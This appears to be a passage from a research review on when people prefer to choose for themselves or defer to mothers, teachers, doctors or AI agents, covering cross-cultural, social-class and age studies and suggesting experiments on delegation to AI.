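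A mother who is close to her son may know which course he would have picked anyway, so Bao and Lam ran an experiment similar to the one in San Francisco. In one class of fifth graders, each child chose one of three word searches, about people, animals or places. The experimenters told another class that their mothers had chosen for them by phone. In fact, no one had phoned the mothers, and the children got the same mix of puzzles as the first class. Another experiment, in two other classes, replaced the mother with the homeroom teacher, who looks after a class throughout the school day.

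The table gives the average motivation in each study, on a scale from 1 to 6. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published statistics. They show how much more motivated children were when they chose for themselves, first for children whose closeness was one standard deviation below average and then for those one standard deviation above.

| Study | Child chose | Other person chose | Gain from choosing, less close children | Gain from choosing, closer children |
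|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses, mother | 5.09 | 4.51 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Word search, mother | 5.00 | 4.32 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Word search, teacher | 4.96 | 4.00 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

None of the gains for the closer children is statistically different from zero. Bao and Lam concluded that freedom of choice matters little to children who are close to the person choosing, and a lot to those who aren't.

Ratings also varied much more when someone else chose. In the teacher experiment, the standard deviation was 0.76 among pupils who chose for themselves and 2.03 among those whose teacher supposedly chose. The second figure is close to the largest possible on that scale, so some of these pupils must have been delighted and others very unhappy. The other two studies had the same pattern to a lesser degree. Letting people choose for themselves may therefore suit nearly everyone fairly well, while choosing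 for them suits some people just as well and others very badly, a difference that an average would not show.

Cheerful children might rate both their mothers and their puzzles highly, and there is some sign of this. Among children who chose their own word search, those closer to their mothers liked it about 0.8 points more, although their mothers had nothing to do with it. But the gap was about 2.0 points among children who thought their mothers had chosen, so cheerfulness probably doesn't explain all of it. Another problem is that closer children who chose for themselves already rated the puzzle about 5.4 out of 6, which left little room for choosing to raise their ratings.

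The design also has weaknesses. Bao and Lam assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so each experiment compared only two classes. In the teacher experiment, every pupil who followed a teacher's choice had the same teacher. If she was unusually divisive, her pupils' ratings would vary widely and depend heavily on how they felt about her, no matter who chose the puzzles. In the study of courses, mothers had chosen for 18 girls and only 5 boys, so gender could explain part of the difference.

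On average, the Hong Kong children were more motivated when they chose for themselves, whereas the Asian American children in San Francisco had done best with their mothers' choices. This is odd if Chinese culture explains the San Francisco result, because the Hong Kong children presumably had more exposure to it. One possible reason is that the experimenters told those who couldn't choose that other pupils had been allowed to. Bao and Lam did this to make the children more aware of their situation, and it may have made them resent it. The Hong Kong children were also a little older than those who did the puzzles in San Francisco, and may have expected more say.

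Children who chose their own word search found more words than those whose mother or teacher chose for them, 16.1 against 13.5 in the mother experiment and 16.7 against 12.8 in the teacher experiment. Closeness to the mother or teacher didn't significantly change this advantage. A pupil who felt close to her teacher might enjoy the teacher's choice as much as her own and still do worse at it. With about fifty children in each experiment, Bao and Lam could easily have missed a moderate effect of closeness, and the classes may have differed in ability in ways that Chinese grades didn't capture. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that people who are happy for someone else to decide will perform just as well.

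### Following someone else's choice willingly

Iyengar and Lepper took their results as a sign that autonomy matters less to children from interdependent cultures. Supporters of self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, replied that having autonomy is different from having a choice. In this theory, autonomy is a basic need in every culture, and people have it when they fully endorse what they are doing.

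A boy whose mother signs him up for piano lessons has autonomy in this sense if he agrees that learning the piano is worthwhile and practises gladly, even though he didn't choose the lessons. A girl who has to pick one of three courses she dislikes has a choice but little autonomy. Deci and Ryan argue that people can make another person's wishes their own, which they call internalization, and that this happens more easily in a close relationship. On this view, the Asian American children who did well with their mothers' puzzles were acting autonomously.

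Bao and Lam tested part of the argument by asking 99 Hong Kong pupils why they did the work in their homeroom teacher's class. The reasons were of four kinds. Intrinsic reasons were about enjoyment, identified reasons about seeing the work as important, introjected reasons about wanting to look smart or avoid feeling bad, and external reasons about pressure such as the teacher watching. Bao and Lam combined the average ratings into an index:

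autonomy = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external.

A pupil who rated the four kinds at 5, 5, 3 and 2 would score 10 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 8. If enjoyment fell to 2 and pressure rose to 5, the score would be 4 + 5 − 3 − 10 = −4. Pupils with higher scores said they tried harder and paid more attention in class, and this link was about equally strong whether or not they felt close to the teacher. In the earlier studies, by contrast, closeness changed how much having a choice mattered. Bao and Lam saw this difference as evidence that choice and autonomy are separate.

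The distinction is reasonable, but the evidence for this use of it is weak. We would expect pupils who say they work because learning is fun to also say they try hard. More importantly, Bao and Lam acknowledge that they didn't measure internalization in the three studies where someone else chose. If researchers count a child as having internalized her mother's choice whenever she works hard at it, no result could show that autonomy is unimportant to her. They would need to ask her whether she endorsed the choice before seeing how hard she worked.

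The two theories also make different predictions about Western children. If people everywhere internalize the wishes of those they are close to, American children should also respond better to their mother's choice than to a stranger's. If the effect depends on an interdependent self, they may not. The European American children in San Francisco did equally badly with both, which favours the second theory. The first could still be right if American children see a mother's choice as pressure even when they love her. According to Bao and Lam, a 2005 study by Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar found that Chinese children who enjoyed schoolwork for its own sake were slightly more eager to please their teacher than other Chinese children, while white children who enjoyed it were slightly less eager than other white children. The correlations were only 0.15 and −0.14, but they fit the idea that pleasing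 an adult means different things to the two groups.

Later studies had mixed results on closeness. *The Chinese Classroom Paradox* compared how Chinese and American children saw controlling behaviour by teachers. Chinese children found the behaviour less controlling and were more motivated in class, but in both countries, children who were close to their teacher found it less controlling. Internalization also helped to explain the link between closeness and motivation in both countries, which favours self-determination theory. But Waterschoot, Vansteenkiste and Soenens (2019) studied how choice affects children's motivation and found that closeness to the teacher made no difference. Closeness can therefore probably make it easier to accept someone else's decisions, in the West as well as in Asia, but not reliably.

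The reply from self-determination theory helps in thinking about delegation even if autonomy turns out not to be universal. A man who lets his wife plan every holiday and is glad to go wherever she picks has given up decision authority but not autonomy. If he goes along only to avoid an argument, he has given up both, though a count of who made each decision would be the same in either case.

### How closely choices follow preferences

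The children in these experiments differed in how they reacted when somebody else chose for them. People may also differ in what they use choices for. If choosing is a way of expressing who you are, you lose a chance to do that when somebody else chooses, but if you mostly just want an umbrella, it matters less who picks it.

*Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six experiments with students in Mumbai and northern California. The Indian students came mostly from prosperous families and regularly bought clothes, music and electronics. A pilot study found that they made such choices about as often as the Americans and valued them about as much, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain any differences between the groups.

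The first two experiments tested whether Indians and Americans both form definite preferences. In one, 90 Indian and 88 American students rated pictures of 72 items, including chairs, shirts and watches, from 1 to 4 and then rated them all again. The two groups formed preferences about equally fast, although Savani and colleagues had expected the Americans to be faster because their culture places more emphasis on having preferences. Neither group's preferences were random.

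The differences appeared when people had to choose. The Indian students took longer, and their ratings predicted their choices less well. In the last two experiments, on how people react when they can't choose the item they receive, the Indian students also seemed less motivated to express their preferences through their choices. Savani and colleagues infer that people in India more often consider what others want or expect, even when this means holding back their own preferences.

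Noisier ratings among the Indian students would also weaken the link between ratings and choices, but wouldn't easily explain why these students reacted differently to having no choice. Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by middle-class students. Someone who doesn't mind which pen she gets may still care a lot about which city her employer sends her to.

If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for software that infers what people like from what they choose. A student in Mumbai who buys the shirt his friends will approve of might prefer a different one. An agent that had watched him shop for a year would predict his next purchase better than it could identify his tastes. Whether this is a mistake depends on what he wants from the agent, since he may think pleasing his friends is a good reason to buy a shirt.

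The number of options can also affect the value of choosing, even within one culture. In *To increase engagement, offer less* (Maimaran, 2017), 42 children aged four and five chose a picture book from either two or seven. Those who chose from two typically looked at their book for about two minutes, and those who chose from seven for about eighty seconds. In a separate study, most children said that choosing from the larger set would be harder but more fun, and that they would prefer it. From an early age, then, people may want more choice without benefiting from it. An experiment comparing six options with none might also have found a larger benefit from choosing if it had offered fewer.

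### When doctors decide about life support

Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar studied a far more serious decision in 2009 than which word search a child gets. They interviewed French and American parents whose infants had died after doctors took them off life support. In France the doctors usually made the decision to withdraw life support, while in the United States the parents did.

In her talk, Iyengar reports that the American parents expressed more negative feelings about what had happened, even up to a year later. But when the interviewers asked whether they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, they said no.

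This is perhaps the clearest example of people wanting to make a decision that seems to make them feel worse. A hospital that followed American parents' stated preferences would let them decide, but one that considered only how they felt a year later might let the doctors decide. The parents could still be consistent, because they may think that deciding was part of their duty to their child and was worth the guilt.

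We can't be sure how much of the difference is due to who decided, because parents weren't randomly assigned to a country. France and the United States also differ in how doctors talk to families, who pays for care, and how people speak about grief. Parents may also find it hard to say that someone else should have made a decision they made themselves, because that could sound like they regret it.

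The study suggests that willingness to let others decide doesn't depend only on whether a culture is Asian or Western, since psychologists usually class both France and the United States as individualist. Normal hospital practice differed between the two countries, and a French mother may have accepted the doctors' decision because that was the usual practice, without feeling close to the doctors or thinking of herself as interdependent. This kind of deference depends on an institution, so it could change if the practice changed. It also doesn't necessarily require people to have the sort of bond with an expert that a mother has with her child.

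### Whether an AI could be the trusted chooser

No machine made the choices in the experiments with mothers, teachers and classmates, so they don't show whether children or adults would respond to an AI's choices as they would to Miss Smith's or their mother's. The experiments on algorithms described earlier don't show this either, because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues didn't offer a friend or a parent as an alternative to the algorithm, and the managers in Raveendhran and colleagues' study didn't know the human assistant.

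The answer probably depends on why the mother's choice worked. If children liked her choices because she knew their tastes, an AI that had learned a user's tastes over several years might do just as well. If they worked hard because they wanted to please her or felt they owed her something, an AI would have trouble replacing her, since few people feel they owe software anything. If choosing was her recognised role, as it was for the French doctors, people might accept an AI's decisions once it was normal for AIs to make them, even if they felt no attachment to the AI.

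Iyengar and Lepper's method could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give adults the same task and tell each one that it was picked by their partner, by an assistant they had used for a year, or by a new assistant. If people responded better to the familiar assistant than to the new one, its knowledge of them would be a likely reason. If they responded equally badly to both assistants and well to their partner, better personalization probably wouldn't help much. Researchers could also ask people beforehand who they would want to choose for them, to see whether those who respond well to someone else's choice are the same people who would delegate it.

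## Studies of social class and the meaning of choice

Most experiments on choices made by other people compare participants by ancestry or nationality, but people within one country also differ in education and money. *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?* (Markus and Schwartz, 2010) argues that Americans without a college degree often respond to choices more as people in Japan or India do than as American graduates do. Only 29 percent of Americans had a four-year degree at the time. If this is right, an American company could misjudge how much control people want even in its own country.

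### What counts as acting well

Markus and Schwartz use "middle class" for Americans with a college education and "working class" for those with a high-school education. They think the two groups learn different ideas of how a good person acts. Middle-class parents often ask children what they would like and encourage them to develop their own tastes, and professional jobs let adults decide how to do their work. People in these settings come to see choice as a way to express themselves.

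Working-class parents more often teach children to know their place and to consider other people first, and their jobs tend to reward following rules. People in these settings learn to value fitting in and responsibility towards others. Stephens and Townsend (2013) add that having little money makes people rely on each other, but also makes them tough and resilient. Snibbe and Markus similarly link acting well in these settings to keeping one's integrity. A mechanic might therefore happily drink whatever coffee a friend brings him, but refuse to let a salesman talk him into a new phone contract.

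The comparison with other countries is inexact because schools and advertisements in East Asia also encourage people to fit in, while working-class Americans live in a country that celebrates independence. Markus and Schwartz think that working-class Americans' interdependence comes mainly from low status. Stephens, Markus and Phillips (2014) point out that most people can act independently or interdependently depending on the situation, so the claim is that classes differ in which comes more easily.

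### Losing a chosen item

Snibbe and Markus (2005) compared Americans with high-school and college educations. In one experiment, people chose between two CDs they had ranked fifth and sixth, then rated them again. College-educated people usually like an item more after choosing it. Psychologists often explain this as people reassuring themselves that they chose well. People with a high-school education didn't rate the chosen CD any higher, which suggests they had less need to justify the choice.

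The experiment may instead show that the two groups choose for different reasons. Suppose a woman rates two CDs about equally because she is in a hurry, then thinks harder and picks one. If she rates them again, she will probably rate the one she picked higher than the other, even though choosing it didn't change her opinion. The gap between the ratings would grow less among people whose choices depend less on their own tastes, so the two groups' results could differ even if they feel the same about a choice once they have made it.

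Snibbe and Markus also tested how people react to losing something they have chosen. College-educated participants reacted badly, but those with a high-school education didn't. Savani and colleagues found a similar difference between countries, the closest parallel between class and country in these studies. They let people choose one of five pens, then told some of them that their pen was the last of its kind and gave them another. European Americans rated the replacement lower than a pen they had chosen freely, while Indians rated both equally well. But people might rate the replacement just as well because they are used to disappointment, rather than because they don't care about choosing.

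### Accepting a pen or looking in the drawer

An experiment by Kim and Markus offered travellers at an airport a choice of five pens, four of one colour and one of another. Among European Americans, 78 percent chose the odd one out, compared with 31 percent of East Asians. Picking at random would give 20 percent, so the East Asians weren't avoiding the unusual pen in this version. But when the pens were split three and two, only 15 percent of East Asians took one of the rarer colour, below the 40 percent expected by chance.

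Stephens, Markus and Townsend (2007) repeated the experiment with Americans of different classes. According to Markus and Schwartz, working-class participants were much less likely than middle-class ones to take the unusual pen. They also had no preference between choosing a pen and accepting one somebody else had chosen. When asked how they would feel if a friend bought the same car, middle-class participants tended to dislike the idea, and one said the car would no longer be unique. Working-class participants tended to like it, and one suggested starting a car club.

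Most of these results are about what people choose, not whether they want to choose. Someone can want the same car as a friend and still insist on picking it themselves. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, tested more directly whether people want to choose. They recruited 89 White adults, 42 with a four-year degree and 47 without. After a survey, the experimenter held out a pen as a thank-you gift and said that participants could have it or see the other options in a drawer. Among participants without a degree, 75 percent took the pen, compared with 52 percent of those with a degree.

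With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 42 percentage points. Class also didn't make individuals much easier to predict. Most people in both groups took the pen, so knowing who had a degree wouldn't have improved on guessing that everyone would take it, which would have been right about 64 percent of the time.

It's also unclear why working-class participants took the pen. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been showing respect for the experimenter or trying not to be a burden. The experimenter was an undergraduate, and about four fifths of the participants met her in a college laboratory, where people without a degree might have felt less comfortable. Someone who takes a pen to be polite may not take advice from software, which has no feelings to hurt.

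Stephens and colleagues tested whether working-class people dislike choice by asking 787 White undergraduates for up to three words they associated with it. The 177 students whose parents had no four-year degree gave a higher share of negative words, on average, than the others (19 versus 14 percent). They also mentioned freedom less often (13 versus 18 percent) and difficulty more often (9 versus 6 percent). But both groups gave far more positive words than negative, so the result is poor evidence that either group would be glad to have no choice.

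In the last experiment, 65 White women at a state university watched a woman who was working with the researchers try on a shirt that she had either chosen or been handed by the experimenter. Participants whose parents had no degree liked the shirt about one standard deviation more when the experimenter had picked it. The other participants liked it about 0.6 standard deviations more when the woman had chosen it, although this difference wasn't statistically significant on its own.

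Participants only watched, so they weren't accepting the shirt out of politeness or to save effort. Stephens and colleagues think working-class women liked the chosen shirt less partly because watching someone choose made them irritable and upset. But those women rated these feelings at only 1.45 on average, on a scale from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researchers also asked about nervousness, but left it out of the measure after finding no differences. Each of the four groups had about 16 women, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

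### Education, income and perceived rank

All of these experiments used education as a stand-in for class. Education is easy to report and predicts income and many habits, but a plumber without a degree may earn more than a teacher and have far more say over his working day. Stephens and colleagues also changed the definition between experiments, from a person's own education to their parents'. The students in the later experiments were on their way to becoming middle class by the first definition.

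Eisen, Ishii and Hitokoto (2018), in *Socioeconomic Status, Reactions to Choice Deprivation in Group Contexts*, tested the idea in a different way and measured education, income and perceived rank separately. They asked 257 American adults, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, to imagine two situations at work. In one, a colleague assigns everyone's tasks without asking what they prefer. In the other, a colleague answers for the whole team when the boss asks for feedback. Participants rated how likely they were to accept this or to demand their own choice, and how much it would restrict their freedom. To report their perceived rank, they placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder with the highest-status people in their community at the top.

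The table gives the correlations between each measure of status and these reactions.

| Measure of status | Accepting the colleague's decision | Demanding one's own choice | Feeling less free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rank | −0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Monthly income | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Education | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

People who ranked themselves higher, or earned more, were somewhat more likely to object, as the theory predicts, but education made no difference. Eisen and colleagues suggest that this may be because their sample was unusually well educated, with 60 percent holding a degree. This explanation is weak because about a hundred participants had no degree, more than twice as many as in the pen experiment. When acceptance and demands are combined, the true correlation with education is probably between −0.12 and 0.12. In the pen experiment, the link between having a degree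 and looking in the drawer was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. Real behaviour may differ from answers about imagined situations, but this result is a reason to doubt that education itself makes Americans want to choose.

When Eisen and colleagues considered all the measures together, income no longer did much to predict people's reactions, but perceived rank still did. Age, gender, education, income and rank jointly explained about 12 percent of the variance in reactions. Even the link with rank may not be an effect of class, because confident people may both rank themselves higher and be quicker to object to a bossy colleague. Participants also ranked themselves after describing how they would react, and imagining standing up for themselves might have led some to give themselves a higher rank.

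### Few choices and costly mistakes

A simpler explanation is that people with little money have learned not to expect much from choosing. They have fewer and worse options, and mistakes hurt them more. A well-paid shopper can throw away an unfamiliar brand of food that his children won't eat, but a father with £30 left for the week may have nothing else to give them. He might associate choice with fear and difficulty even if he admires people who do things their own way.

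Some of the evidence for the cultural theory fits this explanation just as well. In the pen experiment, people without a degree reported having less choice over how they did their work, and people with less choice at work were less likely to look in the drawer. Differences in choice at work accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between the classes, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of choices people said they made on a normal day didn't predict whether they looked.

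Interviews with survivors of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, are similarly ambiguous. Middle-class white survivors more often described what they did as choices, while working-class Black survivors more often talked about staying strong, caring for others and keeping their faith. Markus and Schwartz see this as a difference in how people think about action. But many of the working-class survivors had no means of leaving, so their accounts may accurately reflect how little choice they had. The groups also differed in race, so the interviews can't separate the effects of race and class.

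The 51-society survey by Hilbert and colleagues gives only modest support to an early step in the resources explanation, that people who are short of money feel less in control. Based on the average correlation, financial scarcity explained about 3 percent of the variance in perceived control. The link was strongest in Sweden, where scarcity explained about 26 percent, compared with about 10 percent in Britain (a correlation of −0.31). There was no correlation in India, and in Algeria and Tunisia people who were shorter of money tended to feel more in control.

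In the United States, where the class experiments took place, the correlation was 0.06 and not statistically significant. This doesn't fit the resources explanation, but it may be peculiar to this sample of 228 people, since every other Western country in the survey had a negative correlation. Hilbert and colleagues also cite an American diary study in which people felt more in control when income arrived, and a Swiss study that followed people over time and linked financial scarcity to a reduced sense of mastery. Lack of money probably makes many people feel less in control, but not reliably enough to explain class differences by itself.

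A cleaner who feels little control over her life might care more about choosing her own phone than a lawyer does, because she chooses so little else. The survey didn't measure how much control people wanted or give them anything to choose, so it can't show whether scarcity makes people more willing to let others decide.

Scarcity was less strongly linked to people's sense of control in poorer countries, perhaps because people there have fewer richer neighbours to compare themselves with. Being poorer than others may reduce people's sense of control more than having little money does. This may help to explain why perceived rank predicted reactions better than income. But the researchers looked for this pattern across countries only after their original predictions had failed, and a country's level of economic inequality made no difference.

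### What would change if people had more money

Suppose a warehouse worker gets a job that pays twice as much. If the cultural theory is right, he will still be comfortable letting others choose for him, at least for many years, because he learned this as a child. His children may grow up to insist more on choosing for themselves. If he instead accepted other people's choices because he couldn't afford mistakes, he should start choosing more for himself as soon as he has savings, and choose less again if he loses them.

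The explanations partly overlap. Stephens and Townsend argue that hardship creates interdependent habits over time, so a lack of money could be the original cause even if the habits outlast the hardship. The students with less-educated parents saw choice a little more negatively even though they were already at university, which slightly supports the idea that the habits last. But their families also had lower incomes, so they may still have had more to lose from a mistake.

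Eisen and colleagues suggest studying whether people's ideas about choice change when their status rises or falls. A strong test would offer people the same choice before and after a cash grant, and compare them with similar people who got no grant. The diary study shows that feelings of control can change quickly when money arrives, but it doesn't show that people then ask to make more decisions.

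The difference also matters for policy. Stephens and colleagues mention early research on school vouchers, prescription drug plans and retirement plans, in which working-class Americans didn't always use the chance to choose. If they held back because individual choice was unfamiliar, offering more plans may not help. But if a family passed up a better school because it was an hour away and nobody could drive the child there, providing a bus would help.

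According to *Taking a social class in context perspective* (Stephens et al., 2024), most social-psychological research on class comes from the United States and Western Europe. There is therefore little reason to assume its results hold in countries where most people have never had a middle-class income, or where wealthy families also expect their children to defer.

### Education and income as predictors of delegation to AI

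These experiments didn't involve AI, but taking the pen on offer resembles leaving a default unchanged. If working-class people left software defaults unchanged more often than other people, the developer's default would determine more of their decisions. The cultural theory gives only a weak reason to expect this, because changing a setting doesn't reject a gift or embarrass anyone.

The resources explanation may imply the opposite for agents that handle money. A free pen can't do much harm, but a £40 booking error could leave someone unable to pay for food. A person with little money might therefore insist on approving every payment, even if she lets friends pick the restaurant. If so, a guarantee to refund the agent's mistakes should make her more willing to delegate, and should matter less to a richer user.

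Education and income probably won't predict well whether a person wants to keep a decision, as they didn't in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues. But participants in that experiment were giving up the choice to a stranger, and education and income could matter more when the alternative is an AI agent.

A survey that only compares how often graduates and non-graduates delegate to AI could easily mislead. Graduates may be more likely to have an employer who pays for an agent, or a job in which they can practise using one. Wheeler and colleagues found that people prefer more automation where they have already used AI, so differences in experience could look like differences in preference.

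For example, suppose 60 percent of people who have used an agent would let it book their travel, compared with 20 percent of those who haven't, whatever their education. If 70 percent of graduates and 30 percent of others have used one, then 48 percent of graduates and 32 percent of others would delegate the booking. The gap of 16 percentage points would come entirely from experience. (All of these figures are invented.)

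To measure preference, researchers could give everyone the same free agent and the same practice, and record which decisions each person keeps. They could also promise a randomly chosen half of the participants a refund for any losses the agent causes, which would show how much the fear of losing money affects which decisions people keep. They would need to record education, income and perceived rank separately, because a graduate with debts and a well-paid electrician could have different reasons for checking what the agent does.

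## Experiments and patient surveys on age and involvement in decisions

Older adults usually want fewer options than younger adults do, and older patients are more likely to leave the final decision to a doctor. A person can have one of these preferences without the other, so they don't necessarily reflect a general wish to be less involved. A woman of 78 might want to see four insurance plans instead of forty and still insist on picking one herself. Her neighbour might want to hear about every treatment for his heart condition and then have the doctor choose.

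### How many options people want

In 2006, Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. People could choose from an average of 42 drug plans that year and 55 the next. Of the 43 million who could join, about 4.4 million didn't choose a plan and remained without drug insurance.

*Older Adults Prefer Less Choice Than Young Adults* (Reed, Mikels and Simon, 2008) surveyed 99 Cornell University students aged 18 to 24 and 102 people aged 60 to 94 from two senior centres in New York City about how much choice they wanted. For each of six decisions, participants wrote down how many options they would like and picked which of seven list sizes, from 2 to 26 options, would satisfy them most. The table gives the average of the two answers.

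| Decision | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Drug plans | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Doctors | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Hospitals | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Cars | 19.5 | 6.0 |
| Apartments | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Jams | 8.6 | 5.3 |

Overall, the students wanted an average of 9.8 options and the older adults 4.8. A few students asked for very many cars, which inflates their average, but the age difference remained when Reed and colleagues removed or reduced the extreme answers. By a rough calculation, age group accounted for about 28 percent of the variance in the number of options people wanted. In Hornsey and colleagues' 27-nation survey, age, gender, politics, income and education together explained only about 3 percent of the variance in desire for control. But Reed and colleagues left out everyone between 25 and 59, which makes age look more important than it is in the whole population.

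They also didn't tell participants whether a longer list would contain better or cheaper options. The students may have assumed that it would, while the older adults may have assumed that it would just take longer to read.

*Older Adults Place Lower Value on Choice Relative to Young Adults* (Mikels, Reed and Simon, 2009) asked 53 older and 53 younger adults how much they would pay to have more drug plans to choose from. The younger group, who were about 20 on average, put a higher value on each larger set of plans. The older group, who were about 75, valued the additional plans less. Asking about payment is a useful check on surveys that ask how many options people want, because people can say they want many options without considering the price. However, people with less money would also offer less, regardless of how much they valued choice.

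A 2013 study led by Reed covered people aged 18 to 90. According to The Team W's *100 More Things #184*, the number of options they wanted fell steadily with age across several kinds of decision. If so, the earlier result wasn't peculiar to students.

In *Age differences in option choice*, older adults chose more options than younger ones when buying a medical examination, and about as many when buying a travel package. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the options were features of a single product, such as extra tests, and someone can want both a short list of clinics and a thorough examination.

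### Why older people might want shorter lists

Researchers have suggested several reasons, and the best design for an agent depends on which is correct. If long lists are hard to keep in mind, an agent that sorts and summarises the options might make older users happy to consider more of them. If they make people worry about regretting their choice, better summaries may not help much.

Working memory, which people use to hold several facts in mind at once, declines with age. In *Age Effects and Heuristics in Decision Making*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2009) gave people choices that had an objectively best answer and were designed to resemble picking an insurance or retirement plan. Participants found the best option less often as the number of options grew, and the drop was steeper for older participants.

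Tanius, Wood and colleagues, in *Aging and choice*, had 96 adults under 65 and 96 older ones choose from either 6 or 24 drug plans. People with 24 plans were less likely to pick the right one. Age didn't make performance worse, but numeracy and processing speed affected it. Age may therefore be a stand-in for skills that vary widely among people born in the same year. A retired accountant of 80 may cope with 24 plans better than a man of 40 who struggles with percentages. But the experiment measured how well people chose, and people who choose badly don't necessarily want fewer options.

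Experience may also let older people choose from fewer options, since someone who has bought ten cars may know what she needs after looking at three. But Reed and colleagues' survey suggests that this isn't the main reason for the age gap. If it were, the gap should be small for jam, which students have eaten all their lives, and larger for drug plans, which few of them have had to choose. The older adults wanted 38 percent fewer jams than the students and 32 percent fewer drug plans. Experience may still change how older people search. Besedeš and colleagues found that their older participants relied more on simple rules that led to worse choices, but a lifetime of shopping probably helped little with such artificial problems.

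Another explanation comes from socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that young adults prioritize gathering knowledge and older adults prioritize how they feel. A longer list of options creates more chances for regret, so an older person might keep it short to stay content. In a 2007 study that Reed and colleagues cite, Löckenhoff and Carstensen found that older adults focused more than younger ones on positive information about healthcare options. They also found that changing people's motivation could reduce age differences, a result that poor memory alone can't easily explain.

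Chen, Ma and Pethtel (2011), in *Age Differences in Trade-Off Decisions*, asked 92 young and 92 older adults to choose among four cars, each better in some ways and worse in others. Older adults were more likely to put off the decision, which fits a wish to avoid unpleasant choices. However, putting it off meant continuing to look for other cars, which someone who wants fewer options would be unlikely to do.

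There is also some evidence that long lists bother older people less. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* describes research in which older people choosing from a large assortment had less difficulty and were less dissatisfied than adolescents and younger adults, perhaps because they ignored most of the options. The same review reports that people choosing for someone else were more satisfied with larger assortments, while people choosing for themselves preferred the results of smaller ones. A father who would hate comparing forty insurance plans therefore has a good reason to ask his daughter, who might enjoy doing it for him.

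Finally, older people may want less choice because they doubt their ability to use it. Reed and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Finucane and others in which older adults rated their ability to get information from tables and charts lower than young adults rated theirs. But *How Much Choice Is Too Much?* (Hanoch, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which tested 192 Californians on 3, 10 or 20 hypothetical drug plans, found that older participants did worse and were more often very confident. Someone can believe her memory has declined and still feel sure about a particular plan. Low confidence may explain why some older people want help, but it probably doesn't explain the age difference in general.

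### Who should make the final decision

Medical researchers have a standard way of asking patients who should decide. Degner and Sloan used it in a 1992 study, and *The Control Preferences Scale* (1997) describes it as a set of five cards, each with a statement and a cartoon showing a different role:

1. The patient decides alone.
2. The patient decides after seriously considering the doctor's opinion.
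3. The patient and the doctor share responsibility for the decision.
4. The doctor decides after seriously considering the patient's opinion.
5. The doctor decides alone.

Researchers usually call the first two roles active, the third shared and the last two passive. Patients compare the cards two at a time until the researcher knows their full order of preference. This is more informative than a single favourite because two women who both like sharing best may have different second choices, one to decide herself and the other to leave the decision to the doctor.

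Researchers can also use the full order to check whether the roles form one scale from most to least control. If they do, a person should like each card less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Someone who likes card 3 best, for example, shouldn't prefer card 5 to card 4. Only 16 of the 120 possible orders meet this condition, so researchers would soon notice if patients were thinking about something other than control. This reasoning is a simple version of unfolding theory in psychology. A remaining weakness is that the shared role doesn't specify who has the last word when the patient and the doctor disagree.

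In 2002, the General Social Survey asked 2,765 American adults about three parts of a medical decision. Nearly all (96 percent) wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion. Yet 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, and 44 percent preferred to rely on the doctor's knowledge instead of looking for information themselves. So at least 48 percent wanted to hear the options and give an opinion, but leave the final decision to the doctor. This is close to the consultant's role in Feng and colleagues' scheme for AI agents, in which the user advises and the agent decides.

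Women, healthier people and people with more education were more likely to want an active role, while Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want the doctor to decide. The wish for an active role increased with age up to about 45 and then declined.

### How the question changes the answer

How many people want doctors to decide depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions?* reports that 66 percent of people in England and 70 percent in Sweden wanted a health professional to make decisions about their treatment, while 13 and 10 percent wanted to make their own decisions. But in a Norwegian survey, *Positive attitudes to advance care planning*, only 9.2 percent wanted health care staff to have the final say, and 92.5 percent said it mattered to them to make important healthcare decisions themselves.

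Swedes and Norwegians are unlikely to be this different. The Norwegian survey was about planning ahead for serious illness, which may make people think of the end of life rather than a choice between two antibiotics. It also offered the next of kin as a possible decision-maker. Only about 41 percent of the people invited gave complete answers, and those who did may have been unusually interested in deciding for themselves.

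*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* reviews 44 studies and finds similar patterns. Patients with cancer wanted a passive role more often than patients with other conditions. Patients also gave more passive answers when researchers asked about decisions in general rather than a specific treatment, and when researchers asked after the decision.

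When patients were asked after the decision, the role they said they preferred also more closely matched the one they had. Some patients may have come to prefer whatever role they had, just as the American parents in the French-American study didn't wish they had left the decision to doctors. On average, 60 percent of patients had the role they wanted, and most of the others had wanted more involvement. A doctor who guessed what patients wanted would therefore involve them too little more often than too much.

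Older people and people with less education usually wanted a more passive role. *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England* also found that participants over 75 were more likely than younger ones to want doctors to make treatment decisions, and that women were less likely than men to want this. Preferences on different subjects were only weakly related, so knowing that a man of 80 avoids risks would be little help in predicting whether he wants his doctor to decide.

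Older people differ widely in how much they want to decide about their own treatment. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1 percent of the patients who could answer would rather hand over the decision about life-sustaining treatment, and they named doctors and family members equally often. About half of the patients approached couldn't answer because of their cognitive condition. *Assessing the predictive power of psychological empowerment and health literacy* found that 35.6 percent of older Swiss adults wanted an active role in treatment decisions and 50.9 percent a collaborative one. The surveys asked about different decisions, but even for life-sustaining treatment, more than a quarter of the patients who answered didn't want to hand over the decision.

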